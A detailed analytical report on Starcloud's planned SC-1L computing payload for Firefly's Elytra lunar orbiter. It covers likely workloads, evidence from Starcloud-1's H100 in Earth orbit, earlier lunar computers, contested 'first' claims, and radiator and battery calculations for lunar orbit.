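The speeds given for the three NVIDIA chips are peak speeds for 8-bit arithmetic, and they assume a shortcut that skips some multiplications by zero. Real programs often reach a third of the peak or less. The H100 is about 11 times as fast as the Orin and uses about six times the power. It is about three times as fast as the newer Thor and uses nearly three times the power, so it is little more efficient than the Thor. Data center chips newer than the H100 would do better.

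A rough calculation shows how much of this speed object detection needs. A medium-sized detection model uses about 80 billion operations on an image of 640 by 640 pixels. One Solux picture is as large as 30 of those images, so it needs

30 × 80 billion = 2.4 trillion operations.

At one picture a second, the Solux base unit could manage this at a sixth of its peak speed. At eight pictures a second, the most that gigabit Ethernet can carry uncompressed, the work would take 19 trillion operations a second, which an Orin could easily handle. Six cameras each taking 30 pictures a second would need about 430 trillion, which is too much for a Thor running at a third of its peak speed but manageable for an H100. However, SC-1L would have to receive those pictures as compressed video, and few customers need to analyze the Moon that often.

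A data center GPU would therefore be idle most of the time if it did only ordinary object detection. Searching for very faint objects would make better use of it. When software adds 100 pictures together, the light from a dim spacecraft increases 100-fold, but random noise increases only 10-fold, the square root of 100, so objects ten times fainter become visible.

The difficulty is that the spacecraft moves between pictures, and nobody knows its path in advance. The computer has to shift the pictures and add them again for every path it wants to test. For 10,000 possible paths, that means

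12.4 million pixels × 100 pictures × 10,000 paths = 12.4 trillion additions.

This search is the strongest case for putting a powerful computer next to the cameras. An H100 could finish it in seconds. An Orin might take ten times as long, and the ordinary processor cores in the Solux base unit would probably need several minutes. If the search ran continuously, the H100 would let Elytra cover much more of the sky. The search also needs the original pictures, because compression would remove the faint light that the software adds up.

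The payload might also run large language models that can interpret images, so that an analyst could ask a question in plain English instead of choosing from a fixed list of objects. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 70 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, which is too much for the Orin but fits on the H100 and the Thor. The chip has to read nearly all the parameters from memory to produce each token (a word or part of a word). An H100 can read about 2,000 gigabytes a second, enough for 28 tokens, while the Thor can read 273 gigabytes, enough for about four. The Thor would therefore be slow for a conversation but fast enough to write a short report every hour.

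Starcloud could also use SC-1L for training. A detector trained on pictures of Earth might perform badly in the Moon's harsh light and black shadows. Sending a corrected model to Elytra could take many hours, so adjusting the old one in orbit might be quicker. Training needs several times as much computing per picture as inference, and it goes through the same pictures repeatedly. But someone still has to label the examples, which probably means sending some of them to Earth.

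Radar imaging also needs heavy computing, and Starcloud-1 has processed radar images near Earth. But the only data source Firefly has announced for SC-1L is a camera system.

Starcloud may choose a powerful chip even if the cameras don't need one, because the flight is meant to demonstrate the capabilities of a data center. Firefly may eventually have a similar chip of its own. NVIDIA says later Ocula flights could use newer hardware, such as NVIDIA's Space-1 Vera Rubin Module. If Firefly installs one, it will have less reason to pay Starcloud for computing.

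### Who would use the results?

Firefly has signed several contracts for related services, but none is for SC-1L's results. NASA paid $10 million for data that Firefly had already collected. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has contracted for an Elytra mission that includes tracking objects in space, but that mission will fly near Earth. QASCOM is paying to operate its navigation receiver on the same spacecraft as SC-1L and has not announced a need for AI computing.

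NVIDIA's article lists NASA, the US Space Force, and space, mining and energy companies as customers for Firefly's lunar data, but it mentions no contracts, and Ocula hasn't flown yet. Firefly's chief executive, Jason Kim, told NVIDIA that he believes in a future where "all AI processing and sensing will happen in space". That ambition is for the whole industry and gives little indication of who would pay for SC-1L.

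The clearest demand is for lunar mapping. According to Open Lunar Foundation's *A giant leap in orbital imagery is what we need*, the Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter is aging and NASA hasn't approved a successor. Kim says NASA plans about 30 robotic landings in the coming years, and each will need good pictures of its landing site. In November 2026, Firefly Aerospace announced that NASA had selected it as a vendor for CLPS 2, a $10 billion program. That makes Firefly eligible for work under the program but doesn't guarantee it any.

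But Solux is poorly suited to mapping. From 100 km, each pixel would cover about 30 meters of ground with the 64-degree lens and about 5 meters with the 11-degree lens. The Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter can photograph details of about half a meter from a lower orbit. Ocula's telescopes are the right instrument for mapping, and they have their own processor. SC-1L could help if Firefly gave it access to the telescopes' pictures, but Firefly hasn't announced plans to do that.

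Landing support has the same problem. Better maps would help, since Blue Ghost encountered uncharted hazards. But planners choose a site long before the landing, so there is plenty of time to process the images on Earth. During the descent, the lander has to react within seconds, and its own computer is the safer choice because an orbiter might be on the other side of the Moon.

SC-1L is best suited to tracking spacecraft for defense customers. From Earth, a spacecraft near the Moon looks about 100 times fainter than the same spacecraft in geostationary orbit, because it is ten times as far away. The Moon's glare makes the search harder, and the far side is out of view. A camera in lunar orbit can get much closer. Its operators would want a short list of positions quickly and wouldn't need thousands of pictures of black sky. Firefly says its tracking software has already worked on national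 security missions in Earth orbit.

The market for tracking objects near the Moon is still small because only about a dozen working spacecraft orbit it today. But a military customer might pay to watch even one of them closely, so the number of objects is only a rough guide to the service's value.

In the longer term, a data center around the Moon could sell computing to other companies for their machines. A small rover with little power could send its pictures to an orbiter and receive driving instructions in return. JPL's User Terminal, which will fly on the Mission 2 lander, will test a new radio standard for links between the lunar surface and orbiters. The standard would make it easier for equipment from different companies to share such a service.

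Coverage is a harder problem because a satellite 100 km up stays above a rover's horizon for at most 12 minutes in each two-hour orbit. In a polar orbit, it would pass over a rover near the south pole every time, but its passes would be in view of a rover near the equator only during two periods of about three days each month. Reliable service would take several satellites or a higher orbit, and until then a rover is better off carrying its own Jetson.

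Customers' equipment on the surface also doesn't last long. Blue Ghost worked for about 14 days before the lunar night, when solar panels produce no power and the temperature falls far below what most electronics can survive. In August 2026 Firefly added a Zeno Power payload to one of its Blue Ghost missions to demonstrate how heat from radioactive material could help equipment survive the night. Rovers and instruments that worked for years would produce far more data, and their owners would have more reason to pay for computing nearby.

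## What have earlier flights of AI hardware shown?

Starcloud's first satellite, Starcloud-1, showed in late 2025 that a GPU built for data centers on the ground can run AI models in orbit. Starcloud has said much less about how long the GPU ran and how often it failed, which a paying customer would need to know. Companies and universities have also sent experimental computers to the Moon, but those were much less powerful and most ran only briefly. Starcloud-2, a far larger satellite due to launch in January 2027, is the most likely source of better evidence before SC-1L flies.

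### A small satellite with a large chip

A SpaceX Falcon 9 launched Starcloud-1 from Florida on November 2, 2025, and released it about 74 minutes later. *STARCLOUD-1*, an entry in SatNOGS's volunteer-maintained database, describes a 60-kilogram satellite about the size of a small refrigerator. It carries an Nvidia H100 GPU. According to Data Center Frontier's *Starcloud Launches Orbital AI Data Center With NVIDIA H100 GPU*, the main aim was to test whether such a powerful GPU can work reliably in a vacuum, under radiation and through repeated heating and cooling.

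The satellite circles Earth every 95 minutes at an altitude of about 500 km and stays within 45.4 degrees of the equator, according to Sonik's tracking page *STARCLOUD-1*. By early November 2026 it had completed about 5,600 orbits. Nearly all of them passed through Earth's shadow, so its hardware has warmed and cooled thousands of times.

The satellite's orbit shrank by about 4.6 km between late May and early November 2026. Air drag alone would explain that, so Starcloud is probably letting the satellite sink slowly. At this rate it will stay up for several more years, long enough for a serious endurance test if the electronics last.

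Power looks like the tightest limit on the satellite. SpaceNews' *Starcloud orders Starlink lasers for orbital data center network* (May 2026) reports that Starcloud-2 will generate about 8 kilowatts, around 100 times as much as Starcloud-1. That puts Starcloud-1 at about 80 watts, but even the lower-power PCIe version of the H100 can draw 350 watts:

80 W ÷ 350 W ≈ 23%.

If 80 watts is the average over a whole orbit, the GPU could run at full power for about 22 minutes of each 95-minute orbit, and only if the rest of the satellite used nothing. In that case, Starcloud must have charged a battery and run the chip in bursts, or kept it well below full speed. The factor of 100 is a round number, so the true share could be somewhat higher or lower. Even so, Starcloud-1 almost certainly can't run its GPU nearly all day, as a data center on Earth does.

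### Training on Shakespeare

In the best-known result, Starcloud used the H100 to train a small language model within about six weeks of launch. It used NanoGPT, a compact program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. GeekWire reported in December 2025 that the model was trained on the complete works of Shakespeare and then answered questions in a rough imitation of his English. One answer was "They can it like you from me speak."

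GeekWire doesn't give the size of the model or the length of the run, and neither does Starcloud's page on the satellite. Karpathy's standard recipe for Shakespeare gives a rough idea. It trains a model with about 10.7 million parameters on roughly a megabyte of text, and takes about three minutes on an A100, the GPU that preceded the H100. The program goes through the text about 80 times, which adds up to 82 million characters. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each character, so the total is

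6 × 10.7 million × 82 million ≈ 5.3 million billion operations.

At its peak speed, an H100 could do this in seconds. Meta used about seven billion times as many operations to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, a language model it released in 2024, and ran up to 16,000 H100s at once.

The NanoGPT run was a useful test for a first flight because it showed that the chip had survived the vibration of launch and that its memory, power supply and software worked together in a vacuum.

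The training run is weaker evidence that the chip made no errors, because if radiation changes one of the model's numbers slightly during training, later steps usually correct it. The garbled answer doesn't show whether the chip made errors either, since models this small write garbled sentences on Earth too. A better test would be to run the same program on an identical chip on the ground and compare the two sets of numbers.

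The run also provides very little evidence about training at data-center scale. The hard part of such training is making thousands of chips exchange results many times a minute for weeks, even as some of them fail, and a satellite with one H100 can't test that. In SpaceNews' *Starclouds path to 88,000 computing satellites*, a May 2026 interview, Starcloud chief executive Philip Johnston said the company won't train models in space "anytime soon" because that would mean docking together a large structure. He also expects training to make up less than 1% of AI work within five years. If he is right, Starcloud would lose little by leaving training on the ground.

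### Gemma and the radar images

Starcloud got better sentences when it loaded Gemma, an open model that Google had already trained. It asked Gemma for a witty first statement, and the 46-word reply began "Greetings, Earthlings!"

The model's reply includes the words "I'm Gemma", but on its website Starcloud misleadingly describes the model as "a version of Gemini", a phrase Johnston has also used. Gemma models draw on the same research as Gemini, Google's main commercial model, but they are smaller and anyone can download them.

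GeekWire doesn't report which Gemma model Starcloud used, but any of them would have fit in the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. The largest model in Gemma 3, the current family at the time, has 27 billion parameters, which take up 54 gigabytes at two bytes each. Even that model could have generated the reply in two or three seconds.

This is closer to SC-1L's job than the NanoGPT run, because SC-1L will most likely do inference too. But one short reply is a very light test. Analyzing a stream of camera images for hours would strain the power supply and cooling far more and give rare errors more time to appear.

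The radar work is the most relevant of the three results and the least documented. Synthetic aperture radar, which works at night and through cloud, builds a detailed image by combining echoes that a satellite collects as it moves. In December 2025 Starcloud planned to analyze data from Capella Space, which operates a group of radar satellites. Johnston told GeekWire that the aim was to find useful information in orbit without waiting days for data to arrive over slow radio links. By spring 2026, he was describing Starcloud as the first to do "high-powered inference on SAR data" in space.

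That suggests the work went ahead. Johnston didn't name the model or give the number of images, the running time or any measure of accuracy. It is also unclear how Capella's data reached the H100. Starcloud-1 has no radar of its own, so Starcloud may have loaded the data before launch or sent them up from the ground. Either method would test the chip fairly but wouldn't save any radio time, because the data would already have been on Earth.

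SC-1L would improve on this by using data from cameras on the same spacecraft, so Starcloud could test the whole process, from taking a picture to sending a result to Earth.

### Does Starcloud-1 still work?

The satellite was still transmitting in November 2026, a year after launch. Sonik's volunteers had received 54 frames, or packets of data, the latest on November 7. They count 64% of their 74 attempts over the previous 30 days as successful. The failures don't necessarily mean the satellite has a problem, since a weak antenna or a pass low on the horizon can also cause them.

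SatNOGS listed Starcloud-1 as operational in May 2026, but its volunteers had no decoder for the signal, so they could tell only that the satellite was transmitting. This doesn't show that its H100 GPU was working, because the radio needs only a few watts and can keep transmitting long after the GPU fails.

Johnston said in a spring interview that Starcloud had "an enormous amount of telemetry" on how powerful GPUs behave in space. Telemetry is the data a spacecraft sends about its own condition, such as temperatures, voltages and error counts. Johnston gave none of these figures in the interview, and Starcloud's page on the satellite mostly lists firsts and endorsements.

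The most useful figure missing from Starcloud's announcements is the total time the H100 has run under heavy load. The NanoGPT run and the Gemma reply could together have taken less than ten minutes. The announcements would still be true if the chip had failed after five hours, but if it has since run for 1,000 hours, Starcloud has good evidence that it is durable. Engineers would also want to know how often the computer crashed or restarted, how many memory errors it corrected, how hot the chip became and how much power it drew.

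GeekWire reported that executives "confirmed success" in December, the month after launch. That was early to judge a reliability test, because reliability depends on how hardware holds up over time.

Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) disclosed more about an earlier project, the Spaceborne Computer, which was built from ordinary server parts and sent to the International Space Station in 2017. According to ISS National Lab's *Supercomputing in Space*, the computer was supposed to stay for a year but remained for about a year and a half because the cargo flight schedule changed. Its software slowed the machine and reduced its power when radiation was high. HPE kept an identical computer on the ground for comparison and reported afterwards that nine of the 20 solid-state drives in space had failed.

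Unlike Starcloud-1, that experiment sat in a pressurized cabin where air could help carry away heat, had plenty of power from the station, and had astronauts on hand to replace parts. Starcloud-1's early success is more impressive without these advantages, and the missing figures are more useful to anyone designing later payloads, including SC-1L.

### Starcloud-2 would be a better test

Starcloud-2 will have enough power to keep several chips running. According to GeekWire, Starcloud plans to install multiple H100s, one of NVIDIA's newer B200 chips and hardware from a large cloud company that Johnston wouldn't name. The satellite will weigh 450 kg and be Starcloud's first to run commercial work. Crusoe, which builds and operates AI data centers, is among the early customers.

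| | Starcloud-1 | Starcloud-2 (planned) | SC-1L on Elytra (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | November 2025 | January 2027 | 2028 or later |
| Orbit | About 500 km above Earth | Sun-synchronous, around Earth | Around the Moon |
| Power of whole spacecraft | About 80 W | About 8,000 W | Up to 2,400 W |
| AI chips | One H100 | Several H100s and a B200 | Undisclosed |
| Fastest announced link | Undisclosed | 25 gigabits per second per laser | 10 megabits per second by radio |

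A sun-synchronous orbit passes over each place at about the same local time every day. If Starcloud chooses one that follows the line between day and night, Starcloud-2 will be in sunlight almost constantly and could run its chips around the clock. It would then provide the long record of continuous operation that Starcloud-1 can't.

The lasers will connect it to SpaceX's Starlink satellites, which can pass data to the ground. Each Starcloud satellite will have two laser terminals with a range of up to 4,000 km. Starcloud has ordered more than 50 terminals, enough for at least 25 satellites.

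Starcloud-2 has slipped, though only slightly so far. According to an early description in the directory Factories in Space, the satellite would be fully operational by 2026. In December 2025 Johnston expected to launch it in October 2026. ISS Tracker's *Starcloud files plans for 88,000-satellite constellation* then reported a launch in 2027, and by May 2026 the plan was for a Falcon 9 launch in January 2027. Starcloud raised $250 million in August, so money is unlikely to be the obstacle now, but the work is demanding for a young company. Starcloud had only 12 people in December 2025, and Starcloud-2 will be more than seven times as heavy as the one satellite they had built.

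If Starcloud-2 launches in January 2027 and Blue Ghost Mission 3 at the end of 2028, Starcloud will have almost two years of results before SC-1L flies. But engineers have to finish SC-1L, test it and deliver it to Firefly well before launch, so they may have only about a year to change the hardware in response. They could change the software later.

Some of what Starcloud learns from Starcloud-2 will apply directly to SC-1L. The flight could show how often the GPUs crash, which parts wear out first and whether the software can recover without help. Starcloud-2's large folding radiator, a panel that gives off waste heat, will also be new. Results from its lasers will be less useful, because Firefly hasn't announced a laser for Elytra in lunar orbit. Starcloud-2's 8 kilowatts is more than three times what Elytra can supply to everything on board, so a design that works on Starcloud-2 may be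 too large for the lunar mission.

Starcloud's role in the lunar flight also differs from its long-term plan. Johnston told GeekWire that Starcloud would eventually provide a "box" with power, cooling and a data link, and its customers would supply the chips. On Elytra, Firefly provides the power and the data link, and Starcloud supplies the computer. Starcloud can therefore use SC-1L to test its computing hardware and perhaps its cooling, but it will have to test its power system and data link on Starcloud-2.

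A failure on Starcloud-2 wouldn't necessarily stop SC-1L. If the rocket failed, Starcloud would lose its best source of evidence and have to rely on Starcloud-1 and ground tests. If the GPUs failed, Starcloud would at least know what to fix. Johnston plans to launch several more satellites of this type while waiting for SpaceX's larger Starship rocket, so Starcloud could try again before the end of 2028.

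### Computers that have already gone to the Moon

Starcloud's interest in the Moon predates its deal with Firefly. In December 2025 Johnston told GeekWire that the company was "looking at lunar orbits" for satellites farther from Earth. By then another American company, Lonestar Data Holdings, had sent two data-storage tests to the Moon, both on Intuitive Machines landers.

Lonestar wants to sell storage on or near the Moon as a backup safe from disasters and wars on Earth. Its first test, in February 2024, involved only software. Lonestar used a computer on the IM-1 lander to store and transmit documents, including a copy of the Declaration of Independence sent to the spacecraft while it was on its way to the Moon.

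IM-1 fell on its side when it landed and could operate for only six days, according to DCD (2025), a trade publication about data centers. Its controllers had planned for roughly two weeks on the surface. Even counting the week-long journey, Lonestar's software could have run for two weeks at most and probably ran for much less.

The second test used Lonestar's own hardware. Its Freedom payload, a small computer with 8 terabytes of solid-state storage, launched on the IM-2 lander in late February 2025. *Flexential and Lonestar Partner on First Space-Based Data Center* (Graham, 2025) reported that customers had reserved all the available capacity before launch. That shows some demand, although 8 terabytes is about what a large external hard drive holds.

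IM-2 landed on the Moon on March 6, 2025 but also ended up on its side, this time in a cold crater where its solar panels couldn't recharge the batteries. Intuitive Machines declared the mission over the next day. Lonestar said its tests during the flight had worked. Freedom had at most nine days to run between launch and the lander's last signals, about three of them in lunar orbit.

Lonestar's tests showed that a company could put a commercial computer on someone else's lunar spacecraft and exchange files with it, which Starcloud will also need to do. The tests provide little evidence about AI, because storing a file takes little power and produces little heat, and Freedom's processor was a low-power chip very different from an H100. The two bad landings are poor guides to SC-1L's chances, because Starcloud's payload will stay in orbit.

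Firefly's first Blue Ghost lander carried RadPC, an experimental computer from Montana State University that detects and repairs faults caused by radiation. RadPC worked on the way to the Moon, in lunar orbit and after landing. It was small and didn't run large AI models, but it ran for weeks, compared with days for Lonestar's payload.

In December 2022, the Canadian company Mission Control sent a computer to the Moon on a lander from the Japanese company ispace. The computer carried a neural network meant to identify types of terrain in pictures from a small rover. The lander crashed in April 2023, before the rover could take any pictures on the surface.

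Another American company, Advanced Space, operates CAPSTONE, a NASA spacecraft the size of a microwave oven that entered an elongated orbit around the Moon in November 2022. The company has reported running neural networks on CAPSTONE's computer to help plan its maneuvers. These networks are tiny compared with a language model, but they are AI, and they ran in lunar orbit years before SC-1L is due.

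### Would SC-1L be a first?

On its mission page, Firefly doesn't describe SC-1L as a first, which is sensible because most of the obvious firsts have already been claimed or soon will be.

Firefly has already said it will be the first to run AI processing around the Moon, using the Jetson module in a different payload, Ocula. "We're going to be able to do that for the first time in history," Jason Kim told NVIDIA. CAPSTONE's neural networks make that claim doubtful. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Jetson in Lunar Orbit Signals Commercial GPUs Are Ready for Spaceflight* makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend, a first for "commercial edge AI around the Moon". Either way, Ocula is due to start work before SC-1L.

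SC-1L wouldn't be the first payload to be called the "first lunar data center" either. DCD used the phrase in 2025 for Lonestar's Freedom. Both are data centers only in a very loose sense.

Starcloud's earlier claims have not all been accurate. Starcloud-1 did carry the first H100 into space, but Johnston's claim that Starcloud was "the first to train a model in space" is too broad. In 2023, Vít Růžička of the University of Oxford and colleagues reported training a small image classifier on a satellite operated by the Italian company D-Orbit. On its website, Starcloud claims more narrowly that Starcloud-1 was the first spacecraft to train a large language model, which appears to be correct if a NanoGPT model counts as large.

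Other AI models ran in space before Gemma, although Starcloud's prompt to it suggested that it was the first. The European Space Agency's PhiSat-1 satellite used a neural network to discard cloudy pictures in 2020, and the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton ran a language model on the space station in 2024.

Starcloud also describes the H100 as 100 times more powerful than any GPU previously in space. HPE's second Spaceborne Computer, which reached the station in 2021, carried an NVIDIA T4, a GPU designed for data centers. The T4 can perform 130 trillion 8-bit operations a second. The PCIe version of the H100 is about 12 times as fast, at about 1,500 trillion without the shortcut that skips zeros. The gap is larger for some other kinds of arithmetic, but 100 is generous. The T4's earlier flight also weakens Starcloud's claim, reported by Data Center Frontier, that it flew the first data-center-class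 GPU in orbit.

The record most likely to still be open to SC-1L is the first large data center GPU in lunar orbit. Starcloud would have to use such a chip, which neither company has confirmed, and get it there before anyone else. Someone else could get there first, since the launch could slip to 2029 or later and Firefly may put newer NVIDIA hardware on its own Ocula flights. If SC-1L carries a Jetson or something similar, it will probably be the second of its kind in lunar orbit, after Firefly's own.

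## Can a powerful AI chip be powered and cooled in lunar orbit?

One data center GPU could run in lunar orbit with a radiator of one to two square meters and about 10 kg of batteries, so neither heat nor power rules out a powerful chip on SC-1L. Cooling the chip is harder than powering it, because the Moon's sunlit side gives off so much heat that a radiator facing it would warm the chip.

SC-1L's power draw has not been disclosed, so these estimates assume 500 watts: 350 for a PCIe H100 and 150 for the CPU, memory and power electronics. For comparison, Firefly Aerospace offers payloads on its Blue Ghost lander more than 400 watts. A payload built around a Jetson would probably need less than 250 watts, and its radiator and battery could be proportionally smaller.

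### Shedding 500 watts

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. Data centers on Earth carry it away with moving air or water. There is no air in orbit, so SC-1L can only radiate its heat into space or pass it to the rest of Elytra, which would then have to radiate it.

A spacecraft can also cool itself by evaporating water, but only until the water runs out. The Apollo lunar lander did this, according to the *Lunar Thermal Analysis Guidebook (L-TAG)* (Gomez, Hamill and colleagues, 2022), a NASA course for thermal engineers. The lander's main tank held 367 pounds (166 kg) of water, and this supply limited how long missions could last. Removing 500 watts of heat this way would take about 17 kg of water a day, or around three tonnes in six months, which is probably more than Elytra weighs.

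For lasting heat, that leaves radiation. Every warm surface gives off infrared light, and it also absorbs some from whatever it faces. The difference is the heat it gets rid of:

net power = εσA(T⁴ − T_sink⁴).

- ε is the emissivity, a number from 0 to 1 for how well the surface gives off infrared. Good radiator coatings reach about 0.9.
- σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power.
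- A is the radiator's area in square meters.
- T is the radiator's temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273).
- T_sink is the effective temperature of the surroundings, meaning the temperature of a perfectly black enclosure that would heat the radiator as much as its real surroundings do.

Deep space has a temperature of 2.7 kelvins, which adds only millionths of a watt per square meter. A radiator at 60 °C (333 kelvins) that faces nothing else therefore sheds

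0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 333⁴ ≈ 630 watts per square meter,

and SC-1L would need 500 ÷ 630 ≈ 0.8 square meters, about the size of a small desk.

The heat a radiator gives off rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so a hotter radiator can be much smaller. The radiator would need an area of 0.63 square meters at 80 °C and just over 1 square meter at 40 °C. But heat flows only from hot to cold, so the chip has to be hotter than its radiator. GPUs usually slow down at around 85 to 95 °C, which leaves 25 to 35 degrees between the chip and a radiator at 60 °C.

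### Why the Moon is harder than Earth

Near lunar noon, where the Sun is directly overhead, the ground gives off about 1,270 watts of infrared per square meter. *Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter (LRO) Thermal Design Drivers and Current Thermal Design Concept* (Mastropietro, Simmons and colleagues, 2005) gives that figure, with a range of 1,226 to 1,320 watts, for the cooling design of NASA's lunar mapper. For the dark side, it gives 5.2 watts. A later account of the same spacecraft, *Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter (LRO) Rapid Thermal Design Development* (Baker, Garrison and colleagues), gives a wider range for noon, from 1,114 to 1,335 watts.

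The noon figure is so high because the ground keeps almost none of the heat it receives. The Moon reflects about 7% of the sunlight in the 2005 model, and the ground gives off the rest as infrared from the same spot:

1,368 × (1 − 0.073) ≈ 1,268 watts per square meter.

Lunar soil is a very good insulator, so little heat flows downward. Gomez and colleagues report that Apollo instruments recorded surface temperatures swinging between 76 and 358 kelvins over a lunar day, while the temperature 1.5 meters down stayed at 253 kelvins. The Moon also has no atmosphere or ocean to carry heat to its night side. Earth has both and turns much faster, so it emits infrared more evenly, averaging about 240 watts per square meter.

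A lunar orbiter receives far more infrared from the Moon near noon than near midnight. Averaged over its whole surface, the Moon emits only about a third more than Earth does, so a designer who used that average would badly underestimate the cooling problem. *Thermal Environment for Lunar Orbiting Spacecraft* (2025), a peer-reviewed study from the Harbin Institute of Technology, compared a model of a uniform Moon with one based on measured surface temperatures. The infrared reaching an orbiter never varied by more than 100 watts per square meter in the uniform model, but in the other it peaked at 1,023 near noon and fell to about 20 near midnight.

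A radiator with an emissivity of 0.9 also absorbs about 90% of the infrared that reaches it. If SC-1L's radiator faced the ground near noon from a low orbit, it would absorb

0.9 × 1,023 ≈ 920 watts per square meter,

while giving off 630. It would gain about 290 watts per square meter even with the chip switched off, plus a little reflected sunlight. In the formula, T_sink is now 93 °C. A radiator cooler than that can't shed any heat, however large it is, and a hotter one would be too hot for the chip.

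In a 100 km lunar orbit that passes directly over the noon point, a 60 °C radiator facing the Moon would absorb more heat than it emits for about 31 minutes of each orbit. The same radiator facing straight down from 500 km above Earth would still work, but it would absorb about 190 watts per square meter of infrared, so Starcloud would need 1.1 square meters of radiator instead of 0.8.

### Pointing and shading the radiator

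The best direction for a radiator to face is usually away from the Moon. Mastropietro and colleagues called that side of the spacecraft the logical place for radiators. They rejected surfaces facing the Moon because those would receive too much infrared, and found that the front and back of the spacecraft also became hot on orbits passing near noon.

However, that side faces the Sun near noon. Sunlight is easier to manage than heat from the Moon, because most of its energy comes at much shorter wavelengths than a radiator emits. A mirror-like coating can reflect about 90% of sunlight and still emit infrared well. Baker and colleagues covered the main electronics radiator with such a coating. No ordinary coating can do the same for heat from the Moon because, as Gomez and colleagues explain, the Moon's infrared overlaps in wavelength with the radiator's own. A surface that reflected the Moon's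 infrared would also emit infrared poorly.

A radiator on Elytra's side is a compromise. At an altitude of 100 km, it would receive about 30% of the infrared that the ground below gives off. The following estimates are for the same radiator at 60 °C, with a coating that absorbs 10% of direct sunlight. They leave out sunlight reflected from the ground.

| Direction of the radiator | Heat absorbed (W/m²) | Net heat shed (W/m²) | Area for 500 W |
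|---|---|---|---|
| Empty space | Almost 0 | 630 | 0.8 m² |
| Away from the Moon, in full sunlight | 140 | 490 | 1.0 m² |
| Down toward Earth from 500 km | 190 | 440 | 1.1 m² |
| Sideways over lunar noon, out of the Sun | 340 | 290 | 1.7 m² |
| Down toward lunar noon from 100 km | 920 | −290 | No size is enough |

The sideways case may be the most realistic for SC-1L. Firefly's artwork shows the payload on the side of Elytra, and Schnautz describes a rendering with COLLINS mounted on the side too. If Firefly keeps Elytra's telescopes pointed at the lunar surface, the opposite side will face away from the Moon, but Starcloud may not be able to use that side.

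A radiator facing sideways is easier to cool in orbit than on the ground. *Optimized Radiator Geometries for Hot Lunar Thermal Environments* (2013) gives a minimum temperature of about 325 K (52 °C) for a vertical radiator on the surface at noon. At an altitude of 100 km, a similar radiator is exposed to less of the hot ground, so it could start shedding heat at about 12 °C if it stayed out of the Sun.

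The Harbin study assumes an orbiter that turns as the Sun's direction shifts over the year, so that its heat-shedding side always stays out of sunlight. Firefly could turn Elytra the same way, but each turn would also move the cameras, the antennas and COLLINS.

Engineers can wrap most of a spacecraft in blankets of many thin reflective layers to keep the Moon's heat out, but they can't cover a radiator this way because the blanket would also keep heat in. They could instead put a shade between the radiator and the Moon, ideally a polished one that passes on little of the heat it absorbs. The shade would block part of the radiator's view of space, so the radiator would have to be somewhat larger.

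Heat also has to move easily from the chip to its radiator. Baker and colleagues mounted most of the mapper's electronics on one panel and connected it to the radiator with heat pipes, which are sealed tubes partly filled with a liquid such as ammonia. The liquid evaporates at the warm end and condenses at the cool end, carrying heat without a pump. Because the electronics shared a panel, their combined mass could also absorb brief surges of heat.

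They recommend giving radiators a clear view in the best direction, even if it means redesigning the spacecraft. That was practical for a NASA team building its own orbiter. Elytra is Firefly's spacecraft, and Firefly designed much of it before signing the deal with Starcloud, so SC-1L will probably have to fit the space available.

Small heat sources can also cause problems late in development. During vacuum testing, the NASA team found that the wiring for the mapper's solar panels produced about 40 watts of heat, roughly six times as much as the motors that turned them, and had to modify the hardware. SC-1L would draw about 18 amperes at 28 volts, a common spacecraft voltage, so Firefly will need to account for the heat from its cables too.

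### Storing heat or running in bursts

A payload can also store heat during the hottest part of an orbit and shed it later. The Apollo lunar rovers had blocks of material that absorbed heat by melting. Five kilograms of paraffin wax could absorb all the heat from a 500-watt computer for about half an hour, long enough to pass over the area where it is noon. A working unit would weigh more, because wax conducts heat poorly and needs metal fins to spread it. The radiator would have to refreeze the wax before the next pass.

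Starcloud could also run the chip for a few minutes at a time and let it cool in between. Even without a radiator, ten minutes at 500 watts would warm 20 kg of aluminum by only about 17 °C. If the chip ran for ten minutes in each two-hour orbit, it would average about 42 watts, and a radiator smaller than a sheet of newspaper could shed that heat when it faced away from the Moon.

Short sessions would suit mapping better than tracking an approaching spacecraft, but they could also wear out the hardware. If SC-1L weighed 20 kg, had the 1.7-square-meter radiator needed for noon, and switched off when Elytra entered the Moon's shadow, it would cool from 60 °C to about −27 °C before sunlight returned. This assumes it gets no heat from heaters or the rest of the spacecraft. A dozen such temperature swings a day would strain solder joints, because the materials in a circuit board expand by different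 amounts.

If the chip ran at full power through the shadow, the radiator would settle no lower than about 2 °C, which is a good reason to keep it running if the battery can supply the power. Otherwise, engineers could use louvers that close over the radiator, or heat pipes that stop carrying heat when they get cold. Heaters are simpler, but keeping the radiator at even −20 °C in the dark would take about 350 watts, most of the power the computer uses.

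### Power through the Moon's shadow

A spacecraft 100 km above the Moon circles it in about 118 minutes and can spend up to 46.5 of them in shadow. To keep a 500-watt payload running, the battery would have to deliver

500 watts × 46.5 ÷ 60 hours ≈ 390 watt-hours

on each orbit. An electric car's battery holds well over a hundred times as much, but a car owner doesn't normally drain and recharge it 12 times a day. SC-1L's battery could go through about 2,200 cycles in six months and up to 22,000 in five years.

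Lithium-ion batteries last longer if each cycle uses only part of their charge. For a long mission, Firefly might use a quarter of the capacity per cycle, which would require a 1,560-watt-hour battery weighing about 10 kg. For a six-month test it could perhaps use half, so a 5 kg battery would be enough. Firefly hasn't published the capacity of Elytra's battery.

While Elytra is in sunlight, its solar panels have to run the computer and recharge the battery. If charging wastes a tenth of the energy, the panels must supply 433 watt-hours to the battery during the 71 minutes of sunlight, which takes about 360 watts. The 500-watt payload therefore needs about 860 watts from the panels during that time.

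Firefly Aerospace lists 2,400 watts for Elytra Dark. If that is the panels' output in sunlight, the same arithmetic leaves about 1,390 watts for continuous use. If Elytra needs 600 watts for its own computers, heaters and radio, 790 watts would remain for payloads, enough for one 500-watt SC-1L but not two.

The panels may also produce less power near noon. According to Mastropietro and colleagues, the lunar surface can heat the back of a solar panel almost as much as the Sun heats the front. The panel would be about 40 °C hotter than near Earth, based on a rough heat balance, and typical spacecraft solar cells would lose around a tenth of their output at that temperature.

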